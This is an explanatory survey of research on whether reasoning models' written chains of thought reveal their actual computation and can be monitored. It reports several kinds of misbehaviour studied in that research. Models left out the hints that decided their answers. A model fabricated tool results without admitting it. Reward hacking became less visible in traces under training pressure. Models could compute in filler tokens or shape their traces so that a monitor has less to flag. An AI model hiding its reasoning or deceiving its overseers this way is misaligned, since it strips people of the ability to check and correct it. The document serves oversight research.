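The J-lens scores single tokens, so it might show "black" when the model is representing a black hole. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends it to phrases with Concept Lens. The model first completes high-ranking tokens into candidate phrases, with the original prompt as context. It then reads each phrase in a fixed text, and the software compares the resulting activations with the original one. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the intended phrase appeared among the top ten results 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with a related lens. Finding the right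 candidates was harder than ranking them, since the intended phrase reached the top ten at least 80% of the time when the researchers supplied it as a candidate.

In a natural language autoencoder, one language model turns an activation h into whole paragraphs of text, z, and another turns z back into a vector R(z) (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Training reduces the average of ‖h − R(z)‖². The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

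One of their tests used a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. At the end of the first line, the explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

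Explanations can also contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the description is correct. In the disguised Catalan sequence, for example, 52 identifies 42 but doesn't describe it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

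*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers gave a Qwen model office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. They then checked whether the explanations suggested that the model knew the result was false. The scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use them to compare versions of the method.

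### Named parts inside the network

Some developers build discrete or named parts into the network itself. Later layers take these parts as input, so editing one changes the computation directly. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes two early designs. Codebook Features rounds activations to a small set of discrete codes, much as vector quantisation does for written traces. As with learned codes in a trace, someone still has to find out what each code means. Backpack models represent each token as a weighted sum of "sense vectors", which makes the effect of an edit easier to predict.

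Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, fixes some of the meanings before training. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), it splits its internal vectors into about 33,000 concepts with human labels, about 100,000 that it discovers in training, and a remainder. The score of a possible next token w is a plain sum:

score(w) = Σ a(c)·u(c, w) + r(w)

Here a(c) is the strength of concept c, u(c, w) is its effect on w, and r(w) comes from the remainder. If a concept adds 2 points to a token's score, switching it off at this stage removes exactly those 2 points. Finding a concept with a probe doesn't guarantee that removing it will change the score by a known amount.

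Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes through the concepts, and that removing the remainder has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which have no meaning fixed in advance. The sum of contributions also covers only the last stage of the computation, so it shows how much each concept affected the next token but not how the network computed which concepts to activate.

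Oskin's own design combines units with values between 0 and 1 into conditions such as "A and B" or "A and not B". A penalty of v(1 − v) pushes each value v towards 0 or 1. Averaged over many inputs, the penalty equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance, where μ is the unit's mean. It is zero for a useful detector that is on for half its inputs, but also for a useless unit that is always on. Early training produced many of these, so Oskin added a minimum variance. In the final model, 78% of the inputs to these conditions responded clearly and selectively, but only about half matched a category of words, so a unit that responds clearly can still be hard to name.

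Like patching, editing these parts requires access to the network. They also last for only one forward pass, so a reader who has only the text won't see them.

### Checking one method against the other

Activations can help explain why an edit failed. In the CRUXEval example, a model could keep its answer of 8 after the edit. A researcher could then run the model on the same function with an input of 5, which gives 12, and patch the activations at the prompt tokens into the original run, leaving the edited trace unchanged. If the answer changes from 8 to 12, the model is bypassing the trace through those activations. Repeating the patch at different layers would help show whether the model retrieved a finished result or worked from the input again.

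Editing the text can also test a probe. Suppose a probe finds the running total in (20 + 10) × 3, and someone changes the written 30 to 40. If the model then writes 120, a probe that tracks the total in use should read 40 at later positions. If it still reads 30, it has found a value that the model no longer uses. Forcing the model to answer early, as Goodfire did, is another check and doesn't require access to the activations.

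Reading the trace and probing activations can also miss the same step. Researchers often take a probe's labels from the written steps, so they don't look for steps the trace leaves out. For the shortened Catalan trace, they might train probes for 1, 5 and 42 and miss the unwritten 14. If a J-lens readout showed 14, they would have a reason to look for it, and they could then use a patch to test whether the answer depended on it.

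## How often do the symbols leave out what decided the answer?

A step missing from a trace is hard to find unless you know what to look for, so researchers can plant the deciding factor themselves. They add a hint to a question, check that it changes the model's answer, and read the trace to see whether the hint appears there.

### The hint test

According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They biased models towards certain answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an expert, and found that the models' explanations didn't mention the bias. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer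 than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced.
4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

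The score is the share of traces that acknowledge the hint, among cases where the hint influenced the answer. Some hints presented an option as a Stanford professor's preference, or as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as the answer the automated grader expected, or as one obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key.

Hints written as text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified 69.7% of the traces for these answers as acknowledging the hint, so about three in ten left out what had apparently decided the answer. The table compares this judge with a second method, which searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

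| Model | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. The keyword search accepted any trace that referred to the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. The gap was widest for the professor hint, where the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's view as a reason for their answer. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compared three methods on the same cases. Their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage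 points, and on the professor hint the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

Results are difficult to compare across studies. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model itself may have changed. Comparisons within Young's study are safer. Models acknowledged the hint about their own earlier answer least often (35.5%) and the one about unauthorised access most often (79.4%). Model size made little difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates differed by 24.7 points.

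Some of the apparent omissions may not be real, because a model that changes its answer for a reason other than the hint will sometimes choose the hinted option by chance.

A keyword search also found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress mention of the hint in their answers. However, the prompt asked them only to select an option, so they had little reason to discuss it there. Either way, someone who sees only the answer learns much less than someone who sees the trace.

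### Did the model need to write it down?

The hint test counts every omission of the hint as a failure. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that this conflates incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. They tested three small models, and the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same traces. In one, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. But a trace can contain such a step and still leave out the hint, so both results can be correct.

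They also sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If c of n sampled traces mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 mentions in 10 traces and k = 4, this gives 1 − 70/210 ≈ 0.67. With the professor hint and k = 16, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with k as a sign of incompleteness. But the figure rises for any model that mentions the hint now and then. A model that did so in 13% of its traces would reach 89% after 16 independent attempts, and a monitor normally has only one trace to read. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped.

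METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, offered a different reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can take in "the professor says A" within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. Korbak and colleagues described this difference between needing to write and tending to write. METR therefore made the clues harder. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

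The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues and measured how well each model could decipher them without a trace. It then judged the traces by two standards. The strict standard required the trace to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed standard also accepted a trace that showed every major step of deciphering it. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace misstates where the calculation came from but shows its steps, so it passes only the relaxed standard.

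Models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues, but they almost never failed by the relaxed one when they needed the trace. METR found three runs, out of 21,272 of this kind, in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR also built a detector from OpenAI's o3 to judge whether the model had solved the problem honestly. METR gave it the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even for clues that a model could understand without a trace. One likely reason is that a right answer looks suspicious when nothing in the trace leads to it.

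The clues stood in for harmful reasoning but only loosely resembled it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of them more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on them. METR was concerned that this prompt might also have made the models unusually open about using the clues. The study supports the claim that when a model needs to write to use a piece of information, its trace usually shows that it used it, which is narrower than the claim that traces are faithful.

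### Faithfulness and monitorability

METR's detector could succeed on a trace that failed the test of faithfulness, because that test concerns how the trace relates to the computation behind it, not whether a monitor can use it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability therefore also depends on who is reading. In the paper's example, a faithful trace in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French.

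A trace can also be incomplete but still easy to monitor. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan and colleagues describe a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication. Any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the trace. For this reason, OpenAI tracks monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects what a monitor can detect.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness can't replace evidence of monitorability, or vice versa. In the first of two case studies, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing that direction changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when they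 removed random directions. This is some evidence that the model used the reasoning it wrote, though the researchers don't claim it proves the traces faithful.

A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. They matched the human rating in 42% of cases, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one case, all the jurors accepted an incorrect analysis. The model wrote that null characters, which mark the end of a text in the programming language C, would make a program reserve too little memory. The program reserves enough, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

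A second human expert, given the same material as the jury, agreed moderately well with the original ratings. The jury therefore failed because it couldn't judge the material, and a perfectly faithful trace would have been just as hard for it to judge. Monitoring can fail this way even when a model needs its trace to do the task.

In the second case study, a false claim about an expert's opinion changed some of the model's answers. A monitor classified all 22 test cases correctly, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. Seven patching tests failed to find a compact part of the network responsible for the effect. We therefore can't tell from the monitor's perfect score whether the traces were faithful, or even whether the monitor needed them.

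### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests work only while models follow hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect models to stop following them as they improve. The open models in Young's study still followed between 20.2% and 44.6% of hints on average, depending on the model.

Mayne and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need hints. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar question. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and guesses what the first model will conclude. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the improvement in its accuracy, and the normalised gain divides this by the largest improvement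 possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 percentage points. The normalised gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%, which means the explanations reduce its errors by 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain was 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised. These results are for explanations addressed to the user, but traces led to the same conclusion. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

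Most of the gain doesn't depend on a model having information about itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Only this difference suggests that models have information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. The rest could come from any sensible argument for the answer.

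Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied the measure to the traces of three small reasoning models and found normalised gains of 29.8% to 38.4%. Even a predictor that always knew a model's most common answer would have reached only 64% to 73%, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. But when the changed question led the model to a different answer, reading the trace made predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate, so the benefit came from cases where the answer stayed the same.

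The researchers then trained the models to write shorter traces. One version of Olmo3-7B kept naming glucose as the main sign of diabetes, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Its normalised gain on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. In most of the training settings, the gain fell, making the models harder to predict, but monitors could still detect outside influences about as well as before, except when the traces became very short.

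### Scoring a monitor

To measure monitorability, Guan and colleagues use a score called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor's g-mean² is its true positive rate (the share of runs with the behaviour that it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of runs without the behaviour that it doesn't flag). A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If a model cheats in 5 runs out of 100, a monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero. The score also allows comparison between models that cheat at different rates.

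OpenAI published the score in December 2025 with a suite of 13 evaluations, of three types, in 24 environments. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the suite.

| Type | Example | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A patient's own diagnosis added to a medical case | Evidence that the addition influenced the answer |
| Process | A physics problem with three known routes to the solution | Evidence that the model took one of them |
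| Outcome property | A coding task that is impossible to complete honestly | Evidence that the model cheated to pass the tests |

Interventions need a modified score, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 such answers, or 71%. A monitor that flags at least 71% of them gets full marks for true positives, while one that flags 50% gets 0.50/0.71 ≈ 0.71. This threshold is lenient, because the hint may be responsible for more than the minimum. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint is responsible for 80 of the 85, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still get full marks. The researchers multiply the true positive score by the square root of the product of two true negative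 rates, one with the intervention and one without.

Monitors received the trace alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. In almost every setting, they did substantially better with the trace alone than with the actions and answer alone, and generally did best with everything. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor. Asking the model afterwards whether it had used the hint also helped, especially when the monitor could read both the model's reply and the trace for that reply.

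Monitors did worst where the behaviour needed little thought. In one set of tasks the tools were broken, and the model only had to lie about having finished. Some of these traces contained nothing for a monitor to find, whereas the misses the researchers found in the other outcome-property tasks seemed to come from wrong labels. This agrees with METR's result. Scores were also very low on a test of whether models side with the user when judging personal disputes.

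OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three outside models in the comparison, but every monitor was also an OpenAI model and may have followed their style more easily.

### Testing the measures

The measures can also be wrong. One of OpenAI's evaluations gives a model a reason to answer incorrectly on purpose, and late in a training run this behaviour appeared to become harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues later traced the apparent change to noise. Late in training, the model had mostly stopped failing on purpose but still made ordinary mistakes, and the score penalised monitors for not finding a motive behind them. This happened because about half of the estimated effects come out positive by chance even when an intervention has no effect. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to decide whether there is an effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. With this correction,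 too few cases remained late in training to report a score.

Noise is easier to handle than the lack of a correct answer to compare against. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for faithfulness without knowing a model's underlying reasoning, so every existing measure is a proxy. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) predicted which of two models would be more faithful, then tested several new measures on them. Every measure found a statistically significant difference between the models, but one ranked them in the wrong order, which would have misled a researcher who used only that measure. The prediction itself was based on how openly each model acknowledged influences on its answers, so the experiment compared the measures with another proxy, not with the models' computation.

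## How much can a model compute without writing anything down?

METR's tests suggest that a model usually writes out its reasoning when it can't reach an answer without writing. So how much a trace can leave out depends on how much the model can compute in its activations alone. In a standard Transformer, the number of layers limits this computation, because a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through a token. Extra positions let a model do more within that limit, and some newer designs raise or remove it.

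### Dots in place of steps

A filler token, such as a dot or the next number in a count from 1 to 100, contains no information about the problem. It can still help, because the network computes activations at its position as it does at any other. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). Without filler, the model has to recall both numbers and add them at the last few positions of the prompt. With ten dots after the question, it can recall 74 at one dot and 6 at another, and add them where the answer begins.

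The dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add serial depth. The next token is a dot whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer the way a written result such as 74 would.

Early experiments found that large models did not benefit from filler, such as a row of dots. Wei and colleagues tried dots in 2022, and accuracy stayed near the level of plain prompting. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a later test by Lanham and colleagues with the same result. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues showed that small Transformers can learn to use filler, but only if their training includes worked steps that suit parallel computation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt then found that newer commercial models benefit without such training. With a count to 300 as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions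 that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%.

Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They placed the filler between the question and the answer and included five examples with filler in the prompt. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The table gives accuracy without and with filler on their other tasks.

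| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Give the last letter of a capital city's name | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because the mask prevents those positions from using a question that comes later. The effect isn't universal. A Qwen model with 480 billion parameters gained a little on the capital cities and nothing on addition.

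The largest gains came on the equations, where accuracy doubled. This is surprising because the equations form a chain, and dots should add no serial depth. Given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the question might ask for 3da − 79. The model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, and each value depends on the one before. Readings of the activations showed these values appearing one after another in successively higher layers, at the answer position without dots and across many positions with them. The chain was already short enough for one pass, and the extra positions seem to have made that pass more reliable. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it.

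### What the dots hold

Brauer and colleagues read the activations with the logit lens, a simpler relative of the J-lens that applies the network's final steps to an activation from a middle layer to show which tokens it makes most likely. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

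The researchers then tested whether the answer depended on these activations. They took 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the cached keys and values at 100 dots from one run, the donor, into the other. The donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases, and in 22% of those where the donor run had been right and the other wrong. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. Copying the keys and values changed about 35% of the answers there, but only 6% became the donor's, and most of the rest were wrong.

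These results show that the dots carry information specific to the problem and that the model uses it to answer. The dots may not hold the whole computation, because the model could still read the original question, although it gave the question much less weight when dots were present. In one layer of DeepSeek V3, the share of attention from the answer position to the question fell from 15.8% to between 3% and 4%.

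The same activations can substitute for the missing text. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every dot and layer, subtracted the average over many problems to remove tokens that appear regardless of content, and gave the 50 strongest candidates to another language model. That model identified the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases, without labelled training data. The tasks had one or two definite values, which are much easier to recognise than a plan or a motive, and the method needs access to the network's internals.

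A model can also supply its own filler. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, wrote the requested filler in 71% of attempts when told not to reason in words. In those attempts, writing 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%, and counting to 25 raised it to 45.8%. If any orderly sequence provides room to compute, ordinary sentences about something else might too, and a monitor would find those harder to flag than a long row of dots.

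### Feeding activations back and reusing layers

Latent reasoning removes the need to pass through a token. In Coconut, an early system of this kind, the vector from the top layer at one position becomes the input at the next:

h(i+1, 0) = h(i, L)

An ordinary model turns h(i, L) into a token and looks up that token's vector to start the next pass. Coconut starts the next pass from h(i, L) itself, so the pass can use everything in that vector. CODI, a related system, first passes the vector through a small extra network. In both systems, special tokens mark the start and end of the latent phase, and the model then answers in text.

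Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same layers several times before producing each token. A 60-layer network that runs all its layers four times has a depth of 240 with no extra weights. The table compares the longest chain of layers that could run without any of its results appearing in the text.

| Design | Longest hidden chain | With 60 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | L | 60 |
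| 100 filler tokens | L | 60 |
| All layers run four times for each token | 4 × L | 240 |
| 100 vectors fed back as input | 101 × L | 6,060 |

Looping weakens the serial-depth argument less than feeding vectors back does. With a fixed number of loops, depth is still constant, so the theorems about constant-depth circuits still apply. A long enough serial problem still forces the model to write, though it may have to be several times longer than it would without loops. Feeding vectors back has no such limit, because each vector lengthens the hidden chain. A model that can feed back as many vectors as a problem requires never has to write anything down.

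Korbak and colleagues based their case for monitoring on a model's need to write out its reasoning. If a design removes that need, monitoring can rely only on the model's tendency to write its reasoning out anyway.

### Can people read latent steps?

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first asked whether Coconut and CODI use their latent steps. They trained versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B to use six latent vectors per problem. The table shows the accuracy of the Llama versions on school arithmetic and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about which categories a thing belongs to.

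| Method | Arithmetic | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.1% | 87.8% |
| Written steps | 59.4% | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 56.0% | 99.0% |

Latent reasoning appears to help on the logic puzzles, but the improvement came from the training, and the latent vectors added almost nothing when the models answered. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent phase early, the models almost always gave the same answers, even with no latent vectors at all. Earlier researchers had suggested that the vectors let a model explore many paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer directly, in written steps or in latent steps, so that all three modes had the same training. Coconut's advantage over direct answers disappeared, and CODI's shrank to within 0.4 percentage points.

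The vectors did matter in arithmetic, so the researchers looked for the steps there. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Coconut's vectors, converted to tokens, favoured 30 (10 × 3) at one position, 40 (5 × 8) at a later one and 70 (30 + 40) at the end. The numbers being multiplied appeared among the top ten tokens at earlier positions.

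An automatic search for this pattern across the whole test set worked backwards from the answer, accepting a step only if its inputs appeared before its result. Depending on the model, it found a complete correct solution for up to 65–93% of the problems that the model had answered correctly. Because a search through many candidate tokens can succeed by luck, the researchers also ran it with solutions to other problems of the same length as a comparison. A second method, which didn't require the solution in advance, proposed a step, changed the problem, and checked whether the tokens changed as that step would predict. It found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

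This is encouraging, but both systems learned from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces one written step at a time with a vector, and CODI learns to match the activations of a model that writes, so we should expect their vectors to bear at least some resemblance to written steps. Training a model to reason in vectors by rewarding correct answers would do less to preserve that resemblance. The models were also tiny by current standards, there were only six vectors to inspect, and the problems had at most eight steps.

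### How much fits without a trace

The simplest way to measure how much a deployed model can compute internally is to forbid written reasoning and see what it can still solve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models this way, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. It estimates each model's time horizon, the typical time people need for tasks the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

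Redwood Research treats this time horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could conceal from a monitor, and wants developers to track it. The true amount could be higher, since filler or a better prompt might bring out more. But the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how many steps the model takes. A task may take a person three minutes because they have to look something up, while the model only needs to recall one fact.

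Part of the growth seems to come from pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure success at this by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(i) )

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

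*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) tracks two proxies for monitorability through the stages of building a model. One is how well the model performs without writing out its reasoning. This ability improved as the pretrained model's perplexity fell, and some changes to the architecture improved it further.

The link plausibly exists because human writing often leaves out the working. To predict the 408 in "17 × 24 = 408", a model has to multiply in a single pass, because the text contains no intermediate steps. Pretraining rewards this computation wherever a text skips steps, and a model with lower perplexity has probably learned to do more of it.

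draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the correlation and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has. A correlation across models can't by itself separate perplexity from everything else that improves between generations, such as size and data. For monitoring, the cause may not matter much. Developers pursue lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so they are unlikely to give it up in order to keep models dependent on writing.

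### Control over what the trace says

The OpenAI team's other proxy was controllability, a model's ability to change what it writes in its trace when asked. A model that needs to write down its reasoning might still learn to leave out the parts a monitor would flag.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported reassuring results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Its test, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The score is the share of traces that comply. Across 13 models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule and went on breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

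Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it, possibly because each sentence is another chance to slip. If a model follows a rule in 99% of its sentences, and each sentence is independent of the others, it has a 90% chance of getting through 10 sentences without a slip but only a 5% chance of getting through 300. The protection that length provides could weaken quickly, because at 99.99% per sentence the model would have a 97% chance of getting through all 300.

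In March, reinforcement learning also seemed to help by reducing controllability. One open model with 7 billion parameters lost more than nine-tenths of its controllability during training on mathematics. In November, however, Wang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning, and training on text generated by other models, can increase controllability.

Both findings may be right, because the models were trained differently. Rewarding a small model only for solving mathematics problems does nothing to keep it following instructions about its style. Training for a commercial model covers many more situations, including conversations and instructions, and the skills rewarded there may carry over to the trace. Wang and colleagues call both their proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

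Low control may not have been universal even in March. In the forum post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its trace than any model since, and that nobody noticed at its release because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. He adds that even weaker Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's.

A trace can also become less informative without any instruction. Cheng quotes a Google safety document for Gemini 4 Argon that describes a small experiment in which training put pressure on the content of the trace. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with it became 61% less common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. When Google hid the trace in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A test like CoT-Control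 could miss this change because it measures how well a model follows instructions about its trace, not what training has taught it to leave out.

### GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth, which means looping its layers. According to the report, this improved performance but meant that the model would reveal less of its thinking. Greenblatt responded that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

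Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. He also warned against a race towards models that can't be monitored. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. In Europe, a code of practice now includes such reporting in what AI developers file with the EU's AI Office.

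Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's evaluations showed its ability to rely on monitoring traces to be "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning.
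- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes them much more capable without written reasoning.

Looping isn't on this list. Pachocki has also said that Astra's serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, any loops in Astra add little depth compared with the hundredfold increase that feeding 100 vectors back would allow. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong accepts that the leak briefly made the situation look worse than it is, but still calls it alarming.

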